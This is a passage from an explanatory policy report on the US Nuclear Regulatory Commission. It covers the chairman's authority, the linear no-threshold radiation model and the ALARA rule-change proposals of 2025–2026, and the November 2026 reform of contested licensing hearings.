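This channel existed even while for-cause protection seemed secure, so the NRC was never as insulated as the removal rules implied. But a chairman alone cannot adopt a rule or overturn a decision in a licensing dispute. He can much more easily stop something, because a licence that needs a safety evaluation cannot go ahead until the staff finish it. He can also encourage leniency, since the staff make many decisions without a commission vote, as they did when they dropped the shutdown order for Davis-Besse. A chairman who had wanted that outcome would have needed to persuade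 only the people who reported to him.

Yucca Mountain shows how hard it is to tell whether a president has influenced the commission through its chairman. Obama and Senator Harry Reid of Nevada, who led the Senate's Democrats, both wanted to end the project, and Jaczko did what they wanted. Bell's office found no evidence that either had directed him, and perhaps neither needed to. A president can choose a chairman who already agrees with him, and a chairman who wants to keep the job can work out what the president would like. If the agency had been run by a single administrator whom the president could dismiss, voters would at least have known that the president was responsible for the decision.

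### What a vote is worth

The case for one head is strongest in an emergency. A decision on whether to advise an evacuation may have to be made within hours, and a governor needs to know whose advice counts. The commissioners who fought the 1980 plan accepted this, but emergencies do not explain why a chairman should have so much power the rest of the time. The argument for one head in ordinary management is that it makes one person responsible. If five people jointly run an agency, each can blame the other four for a late review. The House Oversight Committee quoted a study from the period as saying that "no one is accountable for running the agency".

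Rules and licences take months or years anyway, so a few weeks of deliberation add relatively little delay, although NRC commissioners have often taken far longer. Having several commissioners also lets the public hear dissent from people who know the agency from the inside. When the majority weakened the flood protection rule in 2019, Commissioner Jeff Baran could explain in detail what his colleagues had given up. Deputies to a single administrator might have held the same opinion, but they would have risked their jobs by publishing it. The four commissioners who complained about Jaczko could do so because he had no power to fire them.

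Continuity is another reason to prefer a commission, though a weaker one than the staggered terms suggest. When a new president picks a new chairman, the views of most commissioners may not change, and the rules stay the same until the commissioners vote to change them. But the staff's priorities may change within a week, so a company or town that depends on a review in progress may notice the new chairman much sooner than any change in the votes.

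The Kemeny Commission's proposal for licensing appeals offers a way to separate managing the agency from deciding licences. A president could dismiss the administrator for poor management without gaining control over the decision on a particular reactor, because an appeal board would make the final decision on contested licences. The president's influence over those decisions would then depend largely on who appointed the board's members and who could remove them.

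## The radiation risk model and the duty to reduce doses further

Critics who find the NRC too cautious often point to its treatment of radiation doses too small to have observable effects. The agency assumes that even these doses cause some cancers, and it requires companies to keep reducing doses that are already within the legal limits, as far as is reasonable. In a 2025 order published in the Federal Register, President Trump said that the models behind these rules "lack sound scientific basis". Depending on whether he was right, unelected commissioners either had kept needlessly expensive rules for decades or were being asked to set aside the best available evidence.

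### Three predictions for the same dose

The NRC's assumption is the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which holds that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is too small to matter. As a formula:

excess risk = coefficient × dose

The coefficient is the added chance of dying of cancer per unit of dose. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's July 2026 proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*, uses 5 in 10,000 per rem, or 5 percent per sievert. At that rate, someone who receives 1 millisievert (mSv), a thousandth of a sievert, has an added risk of 1 in 20,000 (0.05 × 0.001). If a million people each receive 1 mSv, LNT predicts 50 deaths.

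A threshold model predicts no harm up to some dose, and above it the risk depends only on the excess:

excess risk = coefficient × (dose − threshold)

If the threshold is above 1 mSv, the predicted number of radiation deaths among the same million people is zero. Supporters of a third idea, hormesis, think low doses are good for people, perhaps because they stimulate the body's defences. They would expect slightly fewer cancer deaths than usual.

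These models can give similar risk estimates at high doses but different ones at 1 mSv, the most that the NRC normally allows a licensed facility to give a member of the public in a year. Figures like the 50 deaths are calculated from the model rather than counted. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose advice most regulators follow, warns against treating such figures as forecasts when each person's dose is tiny.

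Radiation burns and some other injuries have thresholds because they appear only after radiation has killed many cells, but cancer can start from a single damaged cell. At low doses, halving the dose roughly halves the number of cells that radiation hits, but does not reduce the damage to each cell it hits. This is the main biological reason to expect cancer risk to rise in a straight line with dose. In 2012 the NRC's staff wrote that a threshold could exist only if cells repaired their DNA perfectly at low doses, or if a single track of radiation could not cause an effect. They thought both unlikely.

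Opponents of LNT reply that cells constantly repair damage and may repair it better when it arrives slowly. Under LNT, a hundred doses of 1 mSv spread over many years carry the same risk as 100 mSv received at once. Many radiation scientists accept part of this objection and divide the slope by a correction factor for low or slow doses. The size of the factor is a matter of judgement, and according to the NRC it has had no practical effect on recommended limits.

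### The survivors and the nuclear workers

The most important evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Since 1950, researchers have followed them, estimated each person's dose from where they were and what shielded them, and compared cancer deaths among people with high, low and almost no exposure. By 2003, nearly 11,000 of about 86,600 survivors with estimated doses had died of solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood). The researchers attributed roughly 5 percent of those deaths to radiation.

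The NRC's proposal quotes the ICRP as saying that the survivors' risk was proportional to dose down to about 100 milligray (about 100 mSv for this kind of radiation). Below that, chance and small biases increasingly hide any effect. The survivors also received their doses almost instantly, while a power plant worker receives a much smaller dose over a career.

INWORKS, an international study of nuclear workers, tests the effect of slow exposure more directly. It followed about 310,000 workers in France, Britain and the United States, most of whom had worn badges that measured their doses. The results published in 2023 included 28,089 deaths from solid cancers. The study estimated that the death rate from these cancers rose by 52 percent per gray of accumulated dose, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 27 to 77 percent. That is an increase of about 5 percent for a worker who accumulated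 100 milligray.

For doses below 100 milligray alone, the estimate was 112 percent per gray, with an interval of 45 to 180 percent. The slope did not become shallower, as it should have if slow, low doses were much less dangerous than LNT implies. However, the intervals are too wide to show that it became steeper. The researchers lacked smoking histories for most workers, so they repeated the analysis without lung cancer, which changed the result only modestly. A threshold of a few milligray would still be hard to rule out with these data.

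The 2006 BEIR VII report, by a committee of the US National Academies, reviewed the earlier evidence and supported the linear model. It estimated that if 100 people each received 100 mSv, about one would develop cancer from that dose and 42 would develop cancer from other causes.

The NRC's proposal also cites *Issues in Interpreting Epidemiologic Studies of Populations Exposed to Low-Dose, High-Energy Photon Radiation*, a 2020 analysis of studies at lower doses, which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem (10 mSv). The NRC allows a worker to receive five times that in one year. The case for a threshold is therefore much weaker for heavily exposed workers than for the public, whose doses from nuclear plants are usually far below 1 mSv a year.

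### Why a bigger study would not settle it

About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers. Among a million people, that is 200,000 deaths, and chance alone would typically move the total up or down by about 400. If each person received an extra 1 mSv, the 50 deaths that LNT predicts would be too few to detect against that variation.

Detecting the effect of a smaller dose requires comparing much larger groups. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 100,000 people in each group for a dose of 100 mSv and about a billion, 10,000 times as many, for 1 mSv.

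Even a study of two billion people could give the wrong answer. Under LNT, 20.005 percent of the exposed group would die of cancer instead of 20 percent, and a very slight difference in how much the groups smoked could easily produce or conceal a gap that small.

Nobody has shown harm at 1 mSv, as some critics of LNT point out, but researchers could not have detected it even if it existed. For the same reason, supporters cannot confirm LNT at that dose. They extrapolate from higher doses, where the effect is visible, using what biologists know about how cancer begins.

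In 1991, when the NRC last overhauled its radiation rules, the commissioners acknowledged that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer. They adopted the linear no-threshold (LNT) model "as a policy matter" because they had no convincing evidence of a threshold. Evidence supported a straight-line relationship between dose and risk down to moderate doses, and the commissioners chose to extend the line to zero. Someone who puts more weight on the cost of needless precautions could accept the same evidence and choose differently.

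### The duty below the limits

The NRC's basic radiation rules, in Part 20 of its regulations, limit a worker's dose to 5 rem (50 mSv) a year and a member of the public's to 0.1 rem (1 mSv). A company that meets these limits must still make "every reasonable effort" to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", a duty known as ALARA. Before a repair in a radioactive area, for example, the company estimates the crew's dose and considers whether shielding, remote tools or a rehearsal that shortens the job would reduce it at a reasonable cost.

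ALARA follows from LNT, because if every dose carries some risk, every reduction has some benefit. The ICRP recommended keeping doses "as low as practicable" in 1959 and later replaced "practicable" with "reasonably achievable". In 1977 it also warned that the real risk at low doses might be smaller than the deliberately cautious straight-line model implied.

The duty to reduce doses further matters more for workers than for the public because the workers' dose limit is 50 times higher. Each risk below is the dose multiplied by the NRC's coefficient.

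| Dose | Added risk of fatal cancer under LNT |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray (0.01 rem) | 1 in 200,000 |
| One year at the public limit (0.1 rem) | 1 in 20,000 |
| One year at the workers' limit (5 rem) | 1 in 400 |

In 1991 the NRC chose the workers' limit so that radiation would be about as deadly as the ordinary hazards of other industries. A year's work at the limit carries a 1 in 400 risk of fatal cancer, far higher than the chance of a fatal accident in most jobs, although the cancer would usually come decades later. The comparison therefore holds only if most workers receive much less than the limit. They do, and the NRC credits companies' efforts to reduce doses, which are generally based on ALARA.

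### What a rem is worth

A company can judge whether a precaution is reasonable by comparing its cost with a dollar value for the dose it avoids. The NRC uses $5,200 per person-rem, in 2014 dollars, which it calculated by multiplying the value it places on preventing one death by the risk of fatal cancer per rem. At a risk of 5 in 10,000 per rem, this is equivalent to about $10 million for each death that LNT predicts. The staff's standard value in the filtered-vent comparison was only $2,000 per person-rem.

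Suppose ten workers maintain a pump and each receives 0.4 rem a year from the job, or 4 person-rem a year together. A lead shield would halve that dose, saving 20 person-rem over ten years. At $5,200 per person-rem, the saving is worth $104,000, ignoring inflation and the discount that economists apply to later benefits. A $60,000 shield passes the test, but a $250,000 shield fails because the company would be paying that much for a 1 in 100 chance of preventing one death.

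This calculation helps a company decide what more to do after it has kept doses within the legal limit and provided the required training and monitoring. The company cannot use it to excuse failing to meet those requirements. Companies can spend more than $5,200 to avoid a person-rem. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the amount they will pay varies widely, and their own benchmarks are generally far above the official value.

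The agency treats this as evidence that ALARA is no longer applied proportionately. In its view, people in the industry have come to expect that they must use any available means of reducing dose. The American Nuclear Society, as quoted by Zhang (2026) in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, made the same complaint. It said companies often minimize doses when they should be weighing costs against benefits, and that this can "lead to more harm than benefit".

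Companies may spend too much on reducing doses because they fear enforcement, but they also have reasons that would remain if the legal duty were removed. A skilled worker who approaches the annual dose limit may become unavailable for the next job, and a company may want to reassure its employees.

### The petitions that the commission refused

In February 2015 the physician Carol Marcus, the radiation safety specialist Mark Miller and a group led by the physicist Mohan Doss petitioned the NRC to stop basing its rules on LNT. They wanted the agency to consider a "vast literature" showing no effects or protective effects at low doses, according to the Health Physics Society's *NRC Seeks Public Comment on Petitions to End Use of LNT Model* (2015). They asked it to remove ALARA and let workers receive up to 10 rem a year. They also asked it to raise the public limit to the same level, a hundredfold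 increase, and to end the lower limits for pregnant women, embryos and children.

The NRC took more than six years to answer. According to a letter Beyond Nuclear (2025) sent to the agency, three commissioners followed the staff's recommendation and voted to refuse. *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2021), the published refusal, said there was "no compelling evidence" on whether hormesis was a valid basis for radiation protection. No authoritative national or international scientific advisory body supported using it to write the rules.

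The commissioners had good grounds to reject such a large change. The petitions relied heavily on hormesis, the claim that low doses are beneficial, and supporting that claim requires much more than doubt about LNT. Someone can think that 1 mSv is probably harmless without concluding that it is beneficial, or that children can safely receive 100 times as much every year. Siegel, Sacks and Greenspan, three critics of LNT with backgrounds in physics and medicine, published a commentary against the decision in a nuclear medicine journal.

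In its 2021 refusal, the NRC also explained that ALARA required a company to take reasonable measures to track doses and, where necessary, reduce them. The company did not have to reach the lowest possible dose or try every possible method. Five years later the agency still considered this description correct, but said that practice had drifted away from it.

### The 2025 order and the agency's answer

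Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both LNT and ALARA and to consider "determinate radiation limits", meaning fixed doses below which a company would have to do little more. He complained that the existing approach made plants protect people from radiation "below naturally occurring levels". But a dose below the natural background can still be harmful. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once estimated that natural radiation, including radon gas, gives people up to about a 1 in 100 lifetime risk of fatal cancer. Whether a company should prevent a much smaller added risk depends on what prevention costs.

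The Energy Department acted before the NRC. Zhang reported that in 2025 the department rewrote its regulations, without a public rulemaking process, to stop using ALARA. Those regulations cover its own reactors and those in a pilot programme for private developers. The NRC, by contrast, invited public comment on its changes before adopting them.

The NRC's proposal, announced on July 1, 2026, kept the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. The agency found "insufficient evidence to refute" the model and no alternative ready for use in regulation. It also rejected fixed limits of the kind Trump had suggested, because there was no scientific consensus on a dose below which radiation does not cause cancer.

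This is strong evidence that the NRC did not keep LNT merely out of habit. The president had called the model unsound, and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, agreed with the administration about speeding up licensing, yet the agency could not justify replacing the model.

ALARA is easier to change on political grounds, because "reasonable" depends partly on how much people want to spend to avoid a small risk. The NRC proposed to delete the term from nearly all its rules and require a "graded approach" instead, in which a company has to do more as expected doses approach the limit. For workers, companies would still have to provide radiation training above 0.1 rem a year and monitor individual doses above 0.5 rem. Between those thresholds and the 5 rem limit, a company could decline a further precaution if it cost more than $5,200 per person-rem avoided. For the public, guidance would let companies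 forgo further analysis if expected doses were below 25 millirem a year, a quarter of the limit.

### Unchanged limits with more exceptions

"Our radiation dose limits remain unchanged," Nieh said in the NRC's press release. This is true of the standard annual limits, but the proposal would make them easier to exceed.

A company could let a worker use some of the dose allowance left over from earlier years. The company would start with 25 rem, five times the annual limit, and subtract the worker's dose from the current year and the previous four. A worker who had received 1 rem in each of those years would have 20 rem left, although the total for any one year could not exceed 10 rem. Under LNT, a 10 rem dose carries a risk of 1 in 200. The current rules allow planned exposures of this size in exceptional circumstances, but they require the company to check the worker's lifetime history. No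 company has reported using the existing procedure since the NRC created it in 1991, and the NRC thinks the paperwork discourages them. Minors and women who have declared a pregnancy could not take part in the new scheme.

A company could also apply for a higher public dose limit at a particular site, and the NRC would remove the current maximum of 500 millirem a year for such requests. The NRC says it would probably approve higher limits in areas outside a company's control only in cases that were brief or affected few people. For some accidents that designers must plan for, the acceptable dose at the edge of the site would rise from 2.5 or 6.3 rem to 10 rem.

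McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists was particularly concerned about routine emissions. The NRC wants to raise its standard for these from 10 to 25 millirem a year, calculated for a hypothetical neighbour with the greatest possible exposure. Over 70 years, that person's added risk of fatal cancer would rise from about 0.035 percent to about 0.09 percent. At 25 millirem, the yearly risk is about 12 in a million, six times the NRC's safety goal of about 2 in a million. However, the goal applies to the population around a plant rather than its most exposed member, and real emissions have been much lower than the standard. An EPA study of 412 licensed facilities found that most gave nobody more than 1 millirem a year and none gave anyone more than 10.

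### The speed limit argument

Nieh explained his objection to ALARA with a driving analogy in an interview with Federal News Network. The speed limit on the Capital Beltway, the motorway around Washington, is 55 miles per hour. If another rule required people to drive "as slow as reasonably achievable", he said, they would not know whether that meant 50, 45 or 25, and different police officers and courts would give different answers.

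He thought this mattered most for very small reactors that companies want to transport or use in remote places. Their designers have to decide how much heavy shielding to include, and ALARA sets no definite point at which they can stop adding it. Operators of established plants can rely on decades of practice and earlier inspections, but a company with a new design has to guess what a reviewer will call reasonable.

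The comparison helps Nieh less than it seems to. Maryland, which contains much of the Beltway, also forbids drivers to go faster than is "reasonable and prudent" in the conditions, even below the posted limit. Courts apply that rule, though it causes some disputes. The NRC's own proposal says that the annual limits for workers are not "demarcations of safety". If risk rises steadily with dose, a worker at 4.9 rem faces almost the same risk as one at 5.1, so meeting the limit cannot be the only thing that matters.

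Lyman answered that ALARA already allows companies to weigh costs, and that the NRC should improve it instead of eliminating it. For example, the agency could have kept the duty and stated that no company had to spend more than $5,200 to avoid a person-rem. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the NRC considered a simpler clarification, that ALARA demands only "reasonable" measures, and concluded that this would probably not work. That conclusion is plausible, because companies kept spending more even after the NRC had published a dollar value and explained in 2021 that ALARA did not mean the lowest possible dose. But neither step was a binding rule, so the agency has not shown that a binding rule would fail.

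The expected savings are also small. The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save the industry $9.53 million a year. Even if all of it went to the country's 94 operating power reactors, each would save only about $100,000 a year. The agency says it could not put a price on every benefit, and cheaper designs for future reactors might be worth more. Still, the estimate gives little support to the idea that ALARA has made existing nuclear plants much more expensive.

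How far doses would rise is uncertain. Existing companies could keep their present programmes, and Nieh did not expect much to change at large reactors. But the low doses of recent decades result partly from ALARA, so they are weak evidence of what would happen without it. A new company with no such programme might design its plant to meet the graded approach and reduce doses no further.

Trump's order required final rules within 18 months, by late November 2026. The NRC had planned to publish the radiation proposal on April 30, but postponed it several times and published it on July 15, with 45 days for comments. It finished its new rule on contested hearings first, publishing it on November 3, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. There was no sign by then of a final rule on ALARA. ASNT, a professional society whose members include industrial radiographers, said the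 rule could take effect in early 2027 if the NRC adopts it. Until a new rule takes effect, NRC-regulated companies and hospitals still have to keep doses as low as is reasonably achievable.

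## Contested licensing hearings and the people who bring them

On November 3, 2026, the NRC published a rule that changes contested hearings, the main procedure by which outsiders can challenge a licence. An outsider who wins a place in a licensing hearing gets a reasoned ruling from judges who did not review the application themselves, whereas someone who petitions for enforcement depends on the agency's managers to take up the complaint. Defenders of hearings see them as a check on an agency that voters could not easily direct, but many developers see them as a way for opponents to delay plants that the NRC's staff have found safe.

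Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to offer a hearing to "any person whose interest may be affected" when it considers granting or amending a licence. Those who request one include neighbours, campaign groups, states, Native American tribes and sometimes businesses that a nearby nuclear site would harm.

In a contested hearing, an opposing party tries to prove the applicant wrong. The mandatory hearings for new reactors are separate and have historically served to confirm that the staff's review was adequate, according to Exchange Monitor (2026).

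### How a case proceeds

Suppose a company applies to build a reactor and a residents' group 20 miles away wants to stop it. Under the rules in force until December 2026, the NRC's staff first check that the application is complete enough to review. They then publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and the group has 60 days to respond.

The group must show that it has standing, meaning that the licence could harm it or one of its members. This is usually easy in a reactor case, because the NRC presumes that people living within about 50 miles could be affected. The agency has also had discretion to admit people without standing, but has hardly ever used it. The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the proposal that led to the November rule, found only two such admissions since 2004. The commissioners overturned one,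 and the other was for the Nuclear Energy Institute, which had standing anyway.

The harder step is to submit at least one admissible contention, a specific objection to the application. The group has to explain the basis of the objection, support it with facts or expert opinion, and show that it is relevant to the licensing decision. It also has to identify a genuine dispute with something in the application or missing from it. "The evacuation plan is inadequate" would fail. The group would do better to point out that the company expects to empty the local hospital in two hours, and attach a statement from the hospital's emergency director that it would take six. The group may not challenge the NRC's rules in the case, so a contention that the public dose limit is too high would fail whatever the evidence.

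The company and the NRC's staff have 25 days to answer, and the group has seven days to reply. A three-member Atomic Safety and Licensing Board then decides which contentions to admit. If it admits none, the group is out of the case.

If the board admits a contention, the two sides disclose relevant documents to each other, and the staff compile a file of their own. The board has generally held the hearing only after the staff finish their technical review. Most of the evidence is in writing, and the judges ask most of the questions. The company has to prove it deserves the licence, but only on the points the board has admitted.

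The loser can appeal to the commissioners. But the board's decision normally takes effect at once, so the NRC can issue the licence while the appeal continues. To stop that, the group has to show that it faces imminent, certain, serious and irreversible harm, or that it is virtually certain to win. After the commissioners rule, a party can go to a federal appeals court, where judges tend to defer to the agency on technical questions.

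The NRC can grant many approvals before a hearing ends, including licence transfers, most licences for radioactive materials, and reactor licence amendments that pose no significant new hazard. Objectors challenge only a small number of those amendments. Their power to delay is mostly limited to large decisions, such as whether a company may build or start a reactor.

### The rules of 1989 and 2004

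The Atomic Energy Commission once believed that the law required something close to a courtroom trial in every case. The NRC gradually abandoned this view, starting in the 1980s with licences for radioactive materials. It found that formal procedures in these cases were seldom needed to establish the facts and often led to what it later called "protracted, costly proceedings".

The most important change for reactors came in 1989, when the NRC began requiring intervenors to have facts or an expert at the outset. Before then, an intervenor had to state the basis of a contention with reasonable precision, and could look for evidence afterwards by demanding documents and questioning witnesses. The NRC wanted boards to spend time only on issues that deserved an "inquiry in depth".

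In 2004 the NRC made informal hearings the norm for most licences. Intervenors lost the automatic right to cross-examine witnesses and could no longer question the other side's experts under oath before the hearing. They also had to submit their contentions with the request for a hearing instead of some weeks later. Federal appeals courts upheld both sets of changes. The NRC was expecting a wave of applications when it made them, as it was again in 2026.

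Intervenors object most to the cost and to having to produce evidence so early. An application can run to thousands of pages, and within 60 days a residents' group has to read the relevant parts and find an engineer willing to sign a statement. Congress has barred the NRC from paying intervenors' expenses, while the company can count its legal and expert fees as project costs.

Groups that challenge a license may also lack access to the evidence they need. At Davis-Besse, the best signs of corrosion were in photographs and maintenance records that belonged to the company. In a licensing case, a group that correctly suspected a problem but had no such documents could fail the admissibility test and never reach the stage at which the company has to disclose them.

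The NRC answers that petitioners can find far more online than they could in 1989, and that boards make allowances for people without lawyers. There is also good reason for some threshold, because if suspicion alone were enough to start the search for documents, anyone could easily delay a plant. But the test excludes people who cannot afford to develop a case as well as people who have none, and a board cannot always tell the two apart.

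### What objectors have changed

The clearest example of opponents correcting the regulator predates the NRC. In 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act began requiring federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their major decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission wrote rules that did as little as possible to comply. Its hearing boards did not have to consider environmental effects unless a party raised them, and they could not question another agency's finding that a plant met water quality standards. For plants already under construction, the commission put off any reconsideration until the operating licence.

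Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland took the commission to court. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), a federal appeals court ruled for them on all of these points and said the commission's reading made a mockery of the law. The commission, under a new chairman, decided not to appeal and rewrote its rules. It then had to examine matters such as the hot water that plants discharge into rivers and bays, even if no one complained.

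Because of the decision, the commission also had to redo the environmental reviews for plants across the country, and it issued few licences for about a year and a half. It could have avoided most of this delay by taking the law seriously in 1970. But utilities with half-built plants paid for the commission's mistake, which helps explain why the industry and environmental groups remember the case differently.

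The Calvert Cliffs challengers won in court, but victories before the agency's own boards have been rarer. One came in January 1984, when a licensing board refused to let the Byron plant in Illinois operate. Local groups had challenged the quality of the construction, and the board had lost confidence in how the owner supervised its contractors. An appeal panel sent the case back for more evidence. Later that year, after hearing about a large reinspection of the contractors' work, the board approved the plant. Byron started up months late, with a much better record of whether its contractors had done their work properly.

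A count of such rulings would understate what intervenors achieve. Many contentions allege an omission, such as a missing analysis that the rules require. If the company then supplies the analysis, the board will usually dismiss the contention because there is nothing left to decide. The intervenor has formally lost, although the application is now more complete. An admitted contention, on the other hand, may take both sides a year of work and change nothing about the plant. To find out which challenges made a difference, a researcher would have to compare applications before and after each one and judge whether the changes mattered to safety.

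### How much of Seabrook's delay came from hearings

Critics of hearings often cite the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, one of the most bitterly contested in the United States. Its owners received a construction permit in July 1976 and finished the first reactor in 1986, but the NRC did not give them a full-power licence until March 1990. By then the main owner had gone bankrupt, and the owners had abandoned the second reactor.

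Construction took ten of the nearly fourteen years between permit and licence. A dispute with opponents over the plant's cooling water stopped work for several months in 1977. A shortage of money and the rising costs that affected most plants of the period accounted for much of the rest of the construction time.

The critics have a better case about the last three and a half years, because the reactor was finished and its owners were paying interest on billions of dollars. The dispute was about evacuation. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had required emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of a plant. Part of Seabrook's zone was in Massachusetts, and in 1986, a few months after Chernobyl, Governor Michael Dukakis refused to take part in the planning because he did not think people on the crowded summer beaches could get away in time.

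The two sides fought this out in a hearing, which took time. But even without a hearing, the NRC's rule would have required a workable emergency plan, and the state would still have refused to help write one. The commissioners eventually changed the rule so that a company could submit its own plan, on the assumption that officials would do their best in a real emergency. The hearings therefore caused only part of the delay. The rest came from the emergency planning rule and an elected governor who had doubts about the site.

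Seabrook is a stronger argument against late hearings than against hearings in general. A year's delay costs far more when a plant is ready to run than before construction begins. The combined licence avoids much of this problem by moving the main hearing ahead of construction. Opponents can object again before the reactor starts, but only over whether the company has built what it promised.

### Texas and the way into court

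In June 2025 the Supreme Court made the NRC's admission rules more important. The agency had licensed a private company to store used reactor fuel temporarily at a site in west Texas. The state and Fasken Land and Minerals, a company with oil and gas interests in the region, argued that the NRC had no legal power to license such a site.

Fasken tried to join the licensing case, but the NRC turned it down and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. Texas commented on the environmental review and wrote to the commissioners but did not try to join the case. A different appeals court nevertheless let both of them sue, on the theory that anyone may challenge an agency that exceeds its legal authority. Four other appeals courts had disagreed with that theory, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Nuclear Regulatory Commission Procedural Issue*.

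The Supreme Court reversed the decision by 6 votes to 3 in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*. Under the Hobbs Act, which governs these lawsuits, only a "party aggrieved" may challenge an NRC licensing order. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that to be a party, one must "either be a license applicant or have successfully intervened in the licensing proceeding", as quoted in Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Texas can’t go to court to block nuclear storage site, justices rule* (2025). He pointed out that a similar law, passed four years earlier, lets any aggrieved "person" sue, so Congress must have meant something narrower by "party".

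An objector who fails the NRC's admissibility test therefore loses both the hearing and the right to challenge the licence in court. The objector can still ask a court to review the refusal, as Fasken did, so the agency cannot keep people out for no reason. But the court will consider only whether the NRC applied its admission rules properly, not whether it should have issued the licence.

The Court never decided whether the NRC may license storage sites of this kind, though according to Mondaq the majority hinted that it may. The three dissenters, led by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought it may not. Texas is a weak example of an objector shut out by the rules, since it never asked to join the hearing. A residents' group that asked to join and was refused for lack of an expert would have a stronger complaint. Calvert Cliffs shows that courts can correct a regulator's mistakes when an objector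 is able to bring a case.

### The rule of November 2026

In 2024, Congress told the NRC to finish hearings on certain reactors within two years of accepting the application. President Trump's 2025 order allowed 18 months for the whole decision on a new reactor. Under the old procedure, the timetable for a contested case would usually have been much longer than 18 months, and boards sometimes overran it.

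The final rule applies to cases the NRC announces on or after December 3, 2026. National Law Review describes three tracks based on the application's complexity.

| Track | Typical applications | Usual time allowed for the NRC's decision | Expected length of the hearing process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A reactor whose design the NRC has not already approved; a uranium enrichment plant | 18 months | About 11 to 13.5 months |
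| Focused | Licence renewals, most amendments, a new reactor of an approved design | 12 months, or 18 with the aim of finishing sooner | About 11 to 13.5 months |
| Expedited | Some small power increases and routine amendments | 6 or 7 months for some types | Under 6 months |

The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reported hearing limits of 18, 12 and 6 months, but the first two figures appear to be the schedules for deciding on the applications.

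Most of the time saved comes from starting the hearing earlier. A board will begin as soon as practicable after it admits a contention, without waiting for the staff to finish their review. The NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, said that the hearing "will never be the long pole in the tent", meaning that the staff's review, not the hearing, would determine when a licence was ready.

The March proposal shows how the agency worked out its deadlines. For the most complex applications, it allowed 60 days to file contentions, 25 for answers, 7 for a reply and 35 for the board to decide which contentions to admit, or 127 days in all. The board then had 110 days to hold the hearing and rule, for a total of 237 days, or about eight months. The NRC added 142 days for a second round, in case new information led to a new contention. Two complete rounds would take 379 days, leaving more than five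 of the 18 months to spare. The figures in the final rule differ somewhat because the agency changed some of the steps.

Each case will have a "Standard Hearing Completion Date". After that date, anyone with a new contention has to meet the stricter test for reopening a closed case. They must show that the issue is significant and would probably have changed the result.

The rule also reduces disclosure. The staff no longer have to compile a hearing file, and the parties may withhold non-public drafts and certain internal messages. The parties commonly left these out already, so the second change may make little difference. But drafts often show disagreement among the staff, as with the draft order to shut down Davis-Besse.

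Objectors gained in one respect, because a licensing board will now preside over any challenge to the transfer of a licence when a company sells a plant. The commissioners used to preside over these challenges themselves.

### What the NRC withdrew

The NRC dropped two of its most disputed proposals after public comment. The first would have allowed only lawyers to represent organizations, including local governments. Members of a residents' association could have represented themselves but not the association. In its proposal, the agency had complained that non-lawyers often misunderstood its procedures and made arguments that a board could not consider. That is probably true, but it is also a sign of how complicated "informal" hearings have become.

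The second proposal would have made the parties argue the substance of a contention before the board decided whether to admit it. The company would have had to file its evidence with its answer, and the group would then have had seven days to respond to the company's experts with its own evidence. The NRC thought this would add little work, because petitioners already submit expert statements. But preparing a statement over 60 days is much easier than rebutting someone else's in a week, and the company would have known for a month or more that the rebuttal was coming.

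The basic standard for admitting a contention stays the same, but petitioners now have to name the legal requirement they think the application violates and say whether they are alleging an omission or an inadequate analysis. A group with a lawyer should be able to do this without difficulty, and it could reduce how much a licensing board has to guess about the group's objection.

### Whether the new rule is an improvement

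*NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, argues that the old process sometimes produced long litigation over issues with little bearing on safety or the environment. The NRC had contributed to this in recent years by often granting extra time for ordinary reasons, such as a complex application or lawyers busy with other cases. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which favours advanced reactors, wanted boards to apply the admission tests more strictly while keeping the public's opportunity to raise concerns.

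An early hearing can help both sides. If the hospital in the earlier example does need six hours to evacuate, the company would rather know before spending another year on the design. An objector has a better chance of changing a plan before the staff have committed to approving it.

The expected savings are modest. In its March proposal, the NRC estimated them at $51.7 million over five years, shared among the industry, the government and the public. That is about $10 million a year, a little over 1 percent of the fees the agency had to collect for 2026. Faster decisions could be worth much more to a company paying interest on a large loan, but only if the hearing would otherwise have been the last part of the licensing process to finish.

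The strongest objection to the new sequence is that the board may rule months before the staff finish their safety evaluation. Under the old sequence, an intervenor could usually read the completed evaluation before the hearing. Designs sometimes change a great deal during the staff's review, as NuScale's did after the company tested its emergency valves. If the evaluation reveals a weakness after the board has ruled, the intervenor has to raise it as a new contention and, after the completion date, also meet the reopening test. A serious flaw should meet that test, but a moderate one that would have earned a full hearing in 2025 may not.

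Tight deadlines are also harder on a volunteer group with one engineer to review the documents than on a large utility, which can assign more lawyers to a case. The NRC's March proposal would generally have allowed extra time only for extraordinary events outside a party's control, such as illness or severe weather. The commissioners would have had a target of 60 days for ruling on an appeal from a board's final decision, which they could exceed in a complicated case.

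Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) quotes Chairman Nieh saying the rule "preserves public participation". It does formally, since the same people may request a hearing on the same grounds as before. The first cases should begin within a few months of the rule taking effect. If boards admit about as many contentions as before but reject most of the later ones under the reopening test, the agency will have saved time partly by hearing less of what its own reviewers discover.

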